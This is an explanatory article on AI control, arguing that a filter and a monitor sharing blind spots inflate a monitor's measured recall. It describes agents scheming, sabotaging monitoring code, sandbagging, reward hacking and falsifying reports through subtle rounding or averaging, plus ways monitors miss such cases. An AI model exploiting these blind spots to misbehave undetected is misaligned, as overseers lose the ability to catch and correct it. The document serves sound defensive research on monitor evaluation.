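# Shared blind spots when the same monitor filters training data and is later deployed

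## What filters and monitors do, and how they can share a blind spot

In AI safety, a monitor is a classifier that checks a deployed AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states for bad behaviour. A filter is a classifier or rule that decides which examples stay in a dataset. Developers filter both the data they use to build monitors and the data they use to train the AI systems those monitors will watch. Filtering and monitoring both require recognising bad behaviour, so developers may want to use the same tool for both, or two tools that work alike, but such tools tend to fail on the same cases. Once the filter has shaped the data, the monitor's failures may not appear in any test, and the results will then overstate how well it works.

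A shared blind spot matters more when AI companies rely more on monitors, and by late 2026 they rely on them a good deal. Companies increasingly run their models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by writing code, browsing the web and using other software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says it is typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should catch plain mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

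Most monitors of this kind are ordinary language models with a prompt. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) describes how they work. The builder gives the model a transcript and a criterion, asks for a 1 or a 0, and uses the probability the model assigns to "1" as the score. Alternatively, the model reasons first and then returns a score from 0 to 100. In both cases the builder picks a threshold, and any transcript that scores above it raises an alarm. The transcript may contain the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before acting), or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Other monitors are probes, small classifiers that read the network's internal activity while it runs.

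### Scoring a monitor

A positive is an example that contains the bad behaviour, whether or not a detector flags it. Recall is the share of positives that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 positives and 50 of 1,000 harmless transcripts has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both rates.

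Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* why the false-positive rate has to stay low. They study scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. They expect it to be rare, so even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm human auditors with false alarms.

Recall is harder to measure because it requires knowing about the positives the monitor missed. This takes ground truth, which is a label that comes from something other than the detectors under test. The cleanest way to get one is to run the code. If an agent had secret instructions to sabotage a monitoring function, Storf and colleagues execute the function at the end of the run and see what it does. They still had to exclude about 49% of the runs with a secret task, because the agent had not completed it and they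 could not tell a failed attempt from no attempt.

People can also supply the labels. AISI built a monitor for cheating in its own evaluations and used examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed. AISI still presents its counts of cheating as lower bounds, which seems right because examples identified by hand will lean towards cheating that people find easy to spot.

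A monitor that misses one positive in five at random will eventually catch an agent that keeps misbehaving. But if it misses one in five because it never recognises a certain kind of positive, it has a blind spot, and an agent that settles on that kind of behaviour can continue undetected indefinitely.

### Where the examples come from

To build a monitor, or to choose between two prompts for one, developers need examples of the behavior it should catch, and real ones are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, write that developers usually have plenty of aligned examples and only a handful of misaligned ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which develops scanners for agent transcripts, found few clear violations in naturally produced transcripts and altered tasks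 and prompts to provoke some. Scheming is rarer still, and Storf and colleagues assume it must be induced artificially.

The easy way to do that is to have a language model write the examples. It can invent a whole transcript, or play a misbehaving agent while another model plays the computer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained its "constitutional classifiers" on synthetic data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as safeguards that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. On spam and honesty tasks, Tyagi and Heimersheim found that adding model-written positive examples could help about as much as doubling the number of real ones, though adding too many made the probes worse.

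A model asked to generate examples with a given label sometimes produces ones that don't match it. *BARRED* (2026), which describes a method for training custom safety classifiers, cites hallucination and labelling errors as the reason to check generated data. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a project that generated training data about what AI agents should have permission to do, 1,542 of 4,413 generated trajectories failed at least one check by a language-model judge. Martin and Roger generated 53,333 dialogues about cyber attacks, some harmful and some innocent, and kept 46,623 after a stronger model graded them.

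Some transcripts generated to show misbehaviour contain none. Storf and colleagues had one model write transcripts and another criticise their realism over several rounds. The critic kept flagging the misbehaviour as unrealistic, and the writer removed it, leaving a convincing transcript of an honest agent under the label "scheming". The team fixed this by telling both models to leave the misbehaviour alone. Errors like this are still a reason to filter generated data before training or testing a monitor on it.

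### The claim, and ten falsified reports

Storf and colleagues, explaining how they built their dataset, write that filtering the data is "functionally very similar" to monitoring it. Two detectors that search the same evidence for the same signs will probably have the same blind spots. The filter then discards the positives it fails to recognise, so the remaining data contains none of the cases the monitor would miss. They give this as the reason for a design choice and don't report measuring it.

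In an invented example, a team wants a monitor that catches agents falsifying reports. It has a language model play an agent that compiles a safety report on a set of pumps, with secret instructions to make failing pumps appear to pass. In ten transcripts the agent does so. Seven of these are crude, with the agent overwriting a pressure reading, for example, or deleting the rows for the worst pumps. In the other three, the agent is subtler. It picks a rounding rule that lifts two pumps over the limit, averages over a longer period so that a recent fault vanishes, or drops the bad readings as sensor errors and adds a plausible note. The model also produces two failed transcripts, in which the agent ignores the secret instructions and writes an honest report.

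The team now runs its filter, a language model that classifies each transcript by whether the agent falsified the report. It flags the seven crude falsifications but not the other five transcripts. Because the team had asked for falsified reports, it assumes those five are failed generations and discards them. That is correct for the two duds, but the other three are subtle falsifications, which were probably the most useful transcripts in the batch.

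The team then tests the monitor, which is the same language model as the filter, given much the same question. It flags all seven falsified reports in the set, so the team records a recall of 100%. On the ten falsified reports that the generator produced, recall is 70%. The team cannot use this test to find a better monitor, because one that notices suspicious rounding would also score seven out of seven.

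A bad filter inflates the monitor's score only if the two are bad at the same things. Suppose the monitor had instead caught the three subtle falsifications and missed three of the crude ones. Its misses would still be in the set, so it would score four out of seven, which understates how well it did.

Researchers sometimes discard positives that a detector cannot see. One of Martin and Roger's test sets, originally from the evaluation group METR, consists of reasoning that models wrote while answering a biology question. Some of those models were also given a maths problem and told to hide their work on it. Martin and Roger removed every transcript in which Claude Opus 4.5 could not find the maths, even though they had shown it both tasks and the monitor would not see both. They argue that nobody can catch a model that never mentions the maths, and it does make little sense to penalise a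 monitor for missing something that is not in the text. But one model's failure to find the maths does not prove that the text holds no trace of it. Recall is therefore measured only on cases that a language model with extra information could recognise.

### Monitor datasets and model datasets

The pump transcripts formed a monitor dataset, meaning examples that developers use to build or test a monitor. A model dataset contains examples they use to train the model that will be monitored. The two are easy to confuse because the same classifier can filter both. A team building a monitor dataset wants clear cases of bad behaviour, so the filter discards the positives it fails to detect. In a model dataset the team wants no bad behaviour, so the filter discards the positives it detects, and the model trains on those it missed.

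If the ten falsified reports were in a new agent's training data, the filter would remove the seven crude ones and leave the three subtle ones. The agent might then learn from those three to round numbers so that failing pumps pass, though experiments are needed to show whether models really learn from such leftovers. If the agent does learn this, a monitor with the filter's blind spot will not flag it. The team would see training data that looks clean and a monitor that raises no alerts, and each would seem to confirm the other.

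So the monitor's misses go unseen in both arrangements, because the monitor dataset doesn't contain them and everyone counts the ones in the model dataset as harmless.

AI developers already filter training data at scale. In one experiment, Anthropic scored every document in a model's pretraining data, the large body of text a language model first learns from, and removed those that a classifier rated as too harmful. It then trained a model from scratch on the remainder, which was harmless "as determined by the classifier". The researchers tried six classification methods, including a fine-tuned constitutional classifier, the same type of tool that Anthropic built to guard models in use. This shows how easily one type of detector can be used both to filter training data and to monitor the deployed model, though it doesn't prove that the two uses share a blind spot.

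A filter can also miss most of the data it is meant to remove. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a classifier filtered fine-tuning data using a forecast of the kinds of misbehaviour the data would cause. One target was sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. The forecast roughly doubled the classifier's recall on sandbagging, but only to 0.21, so nearly four in five sandbagging rows would have stayed in the data.

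In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, filtering happens during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares two uses of a monitor's verdicts. A penalty lowers the model's reward for a flagged attempt. Screening drops the flagged attempt from training, so the model learns nothing from it, but attempts the monitor misses still earn their reward.

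In one experiment by Wong and colleagues, a model learned to pad biographies with invented facts. The probe monitoring it had a recall of 68% on the dataset used to train the probe, but only about 30% on the fabrications that emerged as the model learned to do this. Screening may not have caused the drop, since the probe had been trained on other kinds of text. But anyone relying on the 68% figure would have greatly overestimated how many fabrications the probe caught, and the researchers could see the gap only because they had labels that did not depend on the probe.

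### What counts as the same monitor

In the simplest case, the filter and the monitor are the same model with the same prompt. Their verdicts on the same text then differ only because language models generate text with some randomness, so they share nearly all their blind spots.

More often a team uses the same model with another prompt. The team might prompt the filter to judge whether a transcript is a valid example of falsification, and prompt the monitor to give a suspicion score. A new prompt can shift the threshold or point out a particular trick, but it is less likely to help with something the model does not understand. When Martin and Roger paraphrased the question they put to a fine-tuned classifier, its overall performance did not change, although it could still have made different mistakes.

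A team may also have another model read the same evidence, but this may not provide much of a second opinion. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, two models from different developers, GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, judged the same 100 trajectories with identical inputs and criteria and agreed on 91% of the overall decisions. The paper presents this as reassurance that the choice of judge hardly matters, but it also suggests that switching judges may not remove a blind spot. However, many of those trajectories may have been easy, and overall agreement doesn't show how often both models miss the same positive. A more useful measure would be the error correlation, which is how much more often two detectors are right or wrong together than expected by chance.

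Different models can make the same mistakes for at least one known reason. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that monitors tend to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, a pattern that appeared in the flag rates of every monitor tested. A harmful request in mild language can therefore get past several monitors at once. Even a held-out monitor, one whose verdicts played no part in selecting the data or training the model, may fail where the filter failed.

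Two proposals aim to avoid this problem, one by using a more capable filter and the other by giving the filter more information. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, had already warned that a classifier which cannot identify undesirable content in production will not identify it during development either. It suggests using a slower but more capable model offline, such as a 27-billion-parameter filter with a one-billion-parameter monitor. Storf and colleagues instead filter with a privileged verifier, which gets facts the monitor will not have, such as the instructions used to generate the transcript. In the pump example, a bigger model might flag the odd rounding rule, or might accept it as the smaller one did. A privileged verifier would be told that the agent had planned to hide two failures by rounding, and would only have to check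 that it did.

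## The arithmetic of filtering and measured recall

In the pump example the filter and the monitor were the same model, so recall was 100% on the transcripts the filter kept and 70% on all ten falsified reports. The gap will be smaller for two detectors that overlap only partly. Its size depends on the monitor's recall r, the filter's recall f and their error correlation φ (phi), all measured on actual positives only. φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no verdicts. It is 0 if the detectors catch positives independently of each other, 1 if they catch exactly the same ones, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

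### Monitor datasets

The derivation starts from the chance that both detectors flag the same positive. For independent detectors this is r × f, and otherwise it is r × f plus a covariance. Medical statisticians use the same expression for two tests of one disease, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* warns that leaving out the covariance is only tenable if the tests rest on different biology. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and a verdict that comes out "yes" with probability r has a standard deviation of √(r(1 − r)). So:

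P(both flag) = rf + φ√(r(1 − r)f(1 − f))

A monitor dataset contains only the positives that the filter flagged, which are a fraction f of the total. Dividing by f gives the monitor's recall on them:

measured recall = r + φ√(r(1 − r)(1 − f)/f)

The first term is the true recall and the second is the error that filtering adds. If there are 1,000 positives and both detectors have a recall of 0.7, the filter keeps 700 positives and discards 300, whatever the value of φ. But φ does affect how the monitor's misses are split between the kept and discarded positives.

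| φ | Kept, monitor flags | Kept, monitor misses | Discarded, monitor would flag | Discarded, monitor would miss | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 210 | 210 | 90 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 574 | 126 | 126 | 174 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 1.00 |

The monitor misses 300 positives in every row. When the two recalls are equal, the formula simplifies to r + φ(1 − r), so φ is the share of the monitor's miss rate that filtering hides. At φ = 0.4, the team reports a miss rate of 18% when the true rate is 30%.

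Some developers select data this way. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a pipeline in which several language models judge each generated example. The pipeline excludes any example that is labelled unsafe but that the judges do not recognise as unsafe.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) works through a hypothetical case with the same structure. Blood culture, the usual reference test for typhoid, finds only about half of infections but gives essentially no false positives. In the example, a new test that detects 80% of infections is scored on patients whose blood cultures were positive. If the two tests err independently, the new test scores 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, it scores 96%. The formula above also gives 96%, which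 confirms the algebra. However, Storey and colleagues assumed the 0.4 and say the real correlation is largely unknown.

Two detectors can be correlated simply because the same cases are hard for both, even if neither copies the other. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 positives are crude and 400 are subtle, and each detector catches 90% of the crude ones and 40% of the subtle ones, for an overall recall of 0.7. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group. The filter keeps 540 crude positives and 160 subtle ones, so the subtle share falls from 40% to 23%. The monitor catches 486 and 64 of these, for a measured recall of 0.79. The correlation φ between the two detectors is about 0.29.

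### Model datasets

In a model dataset the filter removes the positives it flags and leaves the rest, a fraction 1 − f. The monitor's recall on those is its total catch minus what both detectors catch, divided by 1 − f:

recall on the positives left behind = r − φ√(r(1 − r)f/(1 − f))

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 200 of them bad, and the filter again has a recall of 0.7. It removes 140 bad examples and leaves 60. The team then runs a second detector on the remaining data. This detector would have caught 70% of the original 200 bad examples. If its errors are independent of the filter's, it finds about 42 of the 60. If the errors are correlated at φ = 0.4, it finds about 25, and at φ = 1 it finds none.

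If the same detector flags nothing on a second pass, that is no evidence that the data is clean, because it would flag nothing whether 60 or 600 bad examples remained. Rerunning a language model may turn up a few borderline cases, but when Storf and colleagues ran their monitors three times over the same transcripts, the scores varied much less between runs than between monitors.

A partly correlated detector is more useful, since it will almost certainly find some of the 60 bad examples and show that the filter missed some. But the team can still underestimate how many. If it finds 25 and divides by the detector's known recall of 0.7, it will estimate that 36 were left, when there were 60.

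Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran into the same problem with images. They wanted to train an image generator on data without unsafe pictures. LlavaGuard, a model that classifies images by safety, flagged 96,000 of their 7.94 million images, and removing those left what they called a 0% pool. They point out that the pool is 0% unsafe only by LlavaGuard's standard. When they ran three other safety classifiers on it, at least two of the three flagged 1.0% of the remaining images, or nearly 80,000, which is not far short of the number LlavaGuard had removed. All three flagged only 0.1%, while at least one flagged 14.7%.

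We can't tell from those figures how many unsafe images LlavaGuard missed, because the four classifiers follow different policies and differ in strictness, and nobody labelled the images independently. The figures do show that the 0% means little by itself, since a second run of LlavaGuard would also have given 0%.

### Why retained data cannot reveal φ

A team that knew φ and f could correct its measured recall, but it cannot work out φ from the data the filter kept. Suppose a monitor dataset contains 700 positives, the monitor flags 574 of them, and the filter discarded another 300. Two quite different pools could have produced these counts.

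| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept: monitor flags | 574 | 574 |
| Kept: monitor misses | 126 | 126 |
| Discarded: monitor would flag | 126 | 246 |
| Discarded: monitor would miss | 174 | 54 |
| Measured recall | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| True recall | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| φ | 0.4 | 0 |

The transcripts kept from pools A and B can be identical, and the monitor then gives them identical verdicts, even though filtering added 12 points to the monitor's recall in pool A and none in pool B.

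The general proof is short. Let a be the monitor's recall on the kept positives and b its recall on the discarded ones. Then

r = fa + (1 − f)b

φ = (a − b)√(f(1 − f)/(r(1 − r)))

The kept data determines a but not b, which could take any value from 0 to 1, and each value of b gives a different φ. With the numbers above, true recall could be anywhere from 0.574 to 0.874, and φ from about −0.25 to 0.76. Collecting more data through the same filter makes the estimate of a more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about b. These ranges also assume the team knows how many positives the filter discarded, which can't be determined from the kept data either.

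Statisticians face this problem when they estimate a population's size from overlapping lists, such as records of war deaths. The same method could estimate how many positives two detectors both missed. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that models can fit the lists identically and still give arbitrarily different totals, because they differ in an assumption about the people on no list that cannot be tested from the lists. They advise against publishing any estimate when nobody can justify such an assumption. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) also calls the observed data "completely uninformative" about the share captured unless the analyst assumes some kind of independence between lists. A team with only filtered data is worse off than someone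 with two lists, because the filter leaves out every positive it missed, including those the monitor would have caught, while the two lists leave out only the people both missed.

The team needs information from outside the kept data. In the example with 600 crude and 400 subtle positives, if the team knew that the filter keeps 90% of the crude ones and 40% of the subtle ones, it could count each crude survivor as 1/0.9 of a case and each subtle survivor as 1/0.4. Recall would then come out at the correct 0.70. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, tested this kind of weighting in simulations and recovered the true figures when they knew the selection probabilities. But if the filter never keeps a certain kind of positive, as happens with a blind spot, there is no survivor to weight.

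Medical researchers often fill the gap with assumptions. The model in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* has seven unknowns when it allows two tests to be correlated. The test results can determine only three, so the analyst has to supply prior information about at least four. Other methods assume the correlation is zero, and they fail when it isn't. In the simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every method of correcting for a flawed reference test did poorly when the reference test's errors were correlated with those of the test under study.

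### Hidden false alarms

Developers also filter harmless examples to check that they are harmless. The verifier that Storf and colleagues applied to their honest transcripts checked whether the agent had avoided actions such as searching for credentials or making up confirmations. In one of their pipelines, they could also tell an honest agent to be clumsy or make accidental errors, because a monitor has to distinguish such an agent from a scheming one. Their verifier was given the agent's instructions. A filter without them could easily classify the clumsy agent as scheming and discard the transcript as mislabelled. A monitor that works the same way would then never be shown an example it would have misclassified.

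The arithmetic is the same as for a model dataset, since here too the team keeps what the filter did not flag. If the monitor's false-positive rate is p and the filter's is q, then

measured false-positive rate = p − φ√(p(1 − p)q/(1 − q))

where φ is now the correlation among harmless examples and may differ from the one among positives. Take 10,000 harmless transcripts and let both rates be 5%. The filter drops 500. Of the 9,500 left, the monitor flags 475 at φ = 0, 285 at φ = 0.4 and none at φ = 1, so its false-positive rate reads 5%, 3% or 0%. A team that trusts the 3% and runs the monitor on 100,000 harmless transcripts will expect 3,000 false alarms and get 5,000.

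Recall and the false-positive rate can therefore both look better than they are at the same time. Corbin and colleagues simulated a medical model that correctly classified 75% of sick patients and 75% of healthy ones. Both figures rose to 85% when they made easy cases more likely to enter the test set, and fell to 63% when they favoured hard cases. Selecting more sick patients or more healthy ones, without regard to difficulty, changed neither figure.

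A team could also relabel as harmless the positives its filter rejects, instead of dropping them, but this makes a good monitor look worse. In the typhoid example, Storey and colleagues also counted everyone with a negative blood culture as healthy, so infections that the new test found and blood culture missed counted as false alarms. The new test truly clears 90% of healthy people, but it appeared to clear only 82% when the two tests were independent and 84% when their correlation was 0.4. The fewer blind spots a monitor shares with the filter, the more relabelling understates its performance.

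### Training and thresholds

So far we have assumed that the monitor is already trained and only its measured score is wrong. If developers also train it on the filtered data, it gets no examples of the kinds of data the filter removed. Lenders have long had the same problem, because they find out whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that giving more weight to unusual accepted applicants does not solve it, because some kinds of applicant appear only among the rejected. One old remedy is to train a model on accepted applicants and use it to label the rejected ones, but this can copy the model's errors into the new labels. A team that used its monitor to label the data the filter removed would run the same risk.

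How much the missing examples matter depends on whether the monitor can generalise to them. A monitor that learns from crude falsifications that a report should match the raw readings may well catch subtle ones too. Kozodoi and colleagues note that some models need no correction when selection depends only on features available to the model. They had an unusual set of loans that a lender had approved at random, so they could test their methods on applicants representative of those the lender faces. They found that correcting the training data had only modest potential and that correcting the evaluation was much more promising. Their results suggest that using corrected estimates to decide what share of applicants to accept improves profit by about 8%.

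A monitor's threshold is a similar decision. Suppose a monitor scores transcripts from 0 to 100, and the team wants the highest threshold that still catches 90% of positives. Of the 700 positives left in its filtered dataset, 630 score above 80, so it chooses 80. The filter discarded another 300 subtle positives, of which 60 score above 80 and 150 score between 50 and 80. Recall on all 1,000 positives is therefore 69%. If the team had seen the discards, it might have lowered the threshold to 50, where the monitor catches 690 of the kept positives and 210 of the discarded ones, or 90% in total. The lower threshold would have caused more false alarms. But the monitor gave those 150 discarded positives intermediate scores, and the team set the threshold too high to catch them because it didn't know they existed.

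Choosing a threshold by false-positive rate avoids this error, because missing positives don't affect that rate. But missing false alarms make the measured rate too low, so a threshold that seems to send 1% of harmless transcripts to the auditors may send several times as many.

### When the argument fails

This holds only if the discarded cases are real positives. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 transcripts labelled as misbehaviour, and a monitor identical to the filter flags 700. Filtering out the other 300 raises the monitor's measured recall from 70% to 100%, and the team sees this rise whether or not those 300 contain misbehaviour. If they are subtle misbehaviour, the 70% was correct. If they are failed generations in which the agent behaved honestly, the monitor correctly left them unflagged, the 100% is correct, and filtering has fixed the labels.

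A filter's discards can easily include good items as well as bad ones. *RARE* (2026), which builds a benchmark for systems that search large collections of documents, reports a human check of a language-model filter. Eight researchers judged 480 items from two filtering stages without treating the model's verdicts as correct. They found that 51 of the 120 rejected items at one stage were valid, as were 59 of 120 at the other. The team had made the filter strict and accepted these losses because it thought losing good questions was better than keeping flawed ones. The questions concerned financial, patent and legal documents, so we can infer little from these proportions about transcripts of misbehaving agents.

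If half of the 300 discarded transcripts were real positives, the monitor's true recall would be 700 out of 850, or 82%. Only 12 of the 30 points that filtering added to its score would be a proper correction, and the other 18 would be false improvement.

The argument also weakens as f approaches 1, because the filter then discards few positives. If a monitor's recall r is below the filter's recall f, its measured recall on the filtered data is at most r/f. With r = 0.7, this limit is 0.78 for f = 0.9 and 0.71 for f = 0.99. The correlation also stays below 1, since two detectors with different recalls cannot catch exactly the same positives. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the upper limit on the covariance as the smaller recall minus the product of the two recalls. For recalls of 0.7 and 0.9, this limits φ to about 0.51.

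Some filters reach a very high recall by accepting many false positives. *DETER* (2026) removed medical documents from a language model's pretraining data with a classifier set to catch as many as possible. On a labelled test set it caught 99% of them, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, 15% of the medical documents would have stayed in. Recognising a medical document is presumably easier than recognising a subtle falsification. When a filter builds a monitor dataset, it keeps what it flags, so a high recall means the team has to keep many failed generations along with the real positives.

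A high f is less reassuring for a model dataset. A filter with a recall of 0.99 would leave only 2 of the 200 bad examples instead of 60, but the monitor is likely to miss those two as well. With r = 0.7, a correlation of just 0.15 lowers the monitor's expected recall on such leftovers to about 2%. The formula doesn't cover whether two examples in 10,000 can do any harm, which depends on how models learn.

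A filter can also discard many real positives without distorting measured recall, if it selects on something unrelated to how hard they are for the monitor to catch. The code checks used to build Storf and colleagues' test set come closer to this than a filter that reads transcripts. Even so, φ may well be above zero there, because an agent that finishes its secret task probably leaves more traces than one that gives up halfway. That would make the completed runs easier for a monitor to catch than the excluded attempts.

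The correlation can also be negative, in which case filtering makes the monitor look worse than it is. In the variation on the pump example where the monitor missed only crude falsifications, φ is about −0.43. Something similar could happen if a team discards the easiest positives to make its test harder.

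## Evidence from medical testing, where only selected patients are checked

Medical researchers have measured this problem for decades. Doctors can confirm some diseases only with a biopsy, an operation or an angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries taken through a catheter), and they reserve these for patients who already look ill. Researchers may then be able to evaluate a cheaper test only on those patients. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity", and instead of the false-positive rate they report specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative.

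### Partial verification and incorporation bias

Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe both biases that matter here. One of them, partial verification bias, arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination and the study counts only patients who got it. The study then leaves out most of the ill patients whom the test missed, which raises measured sensitivity, and most of the healthy patients whom it correctly cleared, which lowers measured specificity. In an extreme case, researchers studied 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right abdomen was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without. It looked useless as a sign because surgeons had hardly ever operated on a child who didn't have it.

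Incorporation bias arises when the diagnosis is based partly on the test being studied, and it raises both sensitivity and specificity. One study measured how well a blood protein, troponin T, predicts major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by raised troponin T.

A filter that works like the monitor combines features of partial verification and incorporation bias. As in partial verification, the cases the monitor would miss disappear from the study. But the patients who remain in a medical study have correct labels because they had a biopsy, whereas the labels on the remaining transcripts in the pump example rested only on the team's request and the filter's verdict, which is closer to incorporation bias. Filtering also tends to hide false alarms on harmless examples, so it raises specificity along with recall, as incorporation bias does. Unlike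 a filter, which discards the cases it misses, a study that defines heart attacks by troponin keeps the patients troponin misses and labels them healthy.

Plain partial verification fits a different situation, in which staff investigate a deployed monitor's alarms and seldom look at anything it let through.

Incorporation bias involves a single test used twice, whereas a filter and a monitor are often two detectors with similar weaknesses, so testing for whooping cough is a better comparison. The traditional test grows the bacterium in culture and misses many infections, while a newer PCR test looks for the bacterium's DNA. Kohn and colleagues report a study of 212 patients with bad coughs, in which researchers combined culture, PCR and antibody tests and concluded that 27 were infected. Culture found eight of the 27 and PCR found ten. PCR caught five of the eight that culture found, so its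 sensitivity was 62.5% measured against culture but 37% measured against all 27.

These counts give an error correlation φ of 0.34, close to the 0.4 that Storey and colleagues had to assume for typhoid. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 27 patients. The 37% may also be too high, because PCR helped identify those patients and the count leaves out any infections that all three methods missed.

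Kohn and colleagues point out that a low score is informative even if it is inflated. Neurosurgeons used X-rays to help decide whether a patient's brain shunt had failed, and a study then scored the X-rays against the surgeons' diagnosis. The X-rays scored badly even with that advantage, so doctors can safely conclude that a normal X-ray does not rule out a failed shunt. By the same reasoning, a monitor with poor recall on data that a similar model filtered is probably a poor monitor.

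### The Begg–Greenes correction

Alonzo (2014) gives a worked example in *Verification Bias*. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. It flags 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy. Doctors then examine all 170 people who tested positive but only 10% of the 830 who tested negative.

| | Ill | Healthy | Never examined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
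| Test positive | 80 | 90 | 0 | 170 |
| Test negative | 2 | 81 | 747 | 830 |

Ignoring the 747 leaves 82 people known to be ill, 80 of whom tested positive, for a sensitivity of 98%. It also leaves 171 people known to be healthy, 81 of whom tested negative, for a specificity of 47%. A fairly good test therefore seems to catch nearly everyone who is ill but raise a false alarm for about half of the healthy.

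Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It works because selection changed the mix of positive and negative results but not the rate of illness within each group. Two of the 83 examined negatives, or 2.4%, were ill. Applied to all 830 negatives, that rate gives 20 ill and 810 healthy. Doctors examined all the positives, so those counts remain 80 ill and 90 healthy. Sensitivity is then 80 out of 100 and specificity 810 out of 900, which are the true values.

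The correction assumes that the decision to examine someone depended only on the recorded test result. (A fuller version allows for other recorded facts, such as age.) This holds if the doctors picked the 83 at random from the negatives. But if they picked people with worrying symptoms, they might have found eight of the 20 missed patients instead of two. The estimate would then be 80 missed patients and a sensitivity of 50%. If the missed patients were instead the ones with no symptoms, the doctors might have found only one, and the estimate would be ten missed patients and a sensitivity of 89%. A shared blind spot causes this second kind of error, because whatever makes a case look harmless to the test also makes it look harmless to whoever decides what to check.

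Real studies can be as lopsided as the invented one. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) uses data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them then had an angiogram, and 427 of those 471 had a positive scan. Without correction, the scan's estimated sensitivity is 97.5% and its specificity is 14%.

Alonzo reanalyzes a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain. Doctors sent 62.5% of those with a positive stress test for an angiogram, but only 6.9% of those with a negative one. Correcting for this selection cuts the estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24%, but the corrected figure is probably unreliable too. It assumes that more than half of the 407 patients with negative tests had diseased arteries, because 15 of the 28 who had angiograms did. The doctors presumably chose those 28 because something else about them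 looked wrong.

Without any assumption about who was selected, the data barely narrow the range for sensitivity. In the 1,000-person example, anywhere from none to all of the 747 unexamined people could be ill, so sensitivity could be anything from 10% to 98%. The upper limit can still be useful. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) applies it to basketball, where the league reviews every foul called in the closing minutes of close games but only those non-calls its staff consider important. In 223 games, the reviewers upheld 591 calls and listed 170 missed fouls. Referees therefore called at least about 2% of fouls and at most 78%, since any missed foul the reviewers left out would lower the figure from 78%.

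### When few missed cases turn up

Even when its assumption holds, the correction scales up the number of cases doctors find among the negatives they examine, which is often very small. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, consider a cancer scan given to 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. The correction lowers the estimated sensitivity from 91% to 57%, because each of the five cancers found after a normal scan is counted as ten. Cronin and Vickers then vary the number of cancers found in those 40 biopsies.

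| Cancers found in the 40 people with normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

A sample of 40 could plausibly contain two cancers instead of five by chance, which would change the answer by 20 points.

They also ran a simulation with 5,000 patients, a tenth of them ill. They scored the test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The true AUC was 0.75. About 10% of patients had the definitive examination, and the chance of having it rose from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of test scores to 34% in the highest. Selection depended only on the score, so the method's assumption was exactly true. Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected AUC averaged 0.758, close to the true value. But the middle 95% of results ran from 0.58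 to 0.86, which is about as precise as a study of 100 patients who were all examined, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

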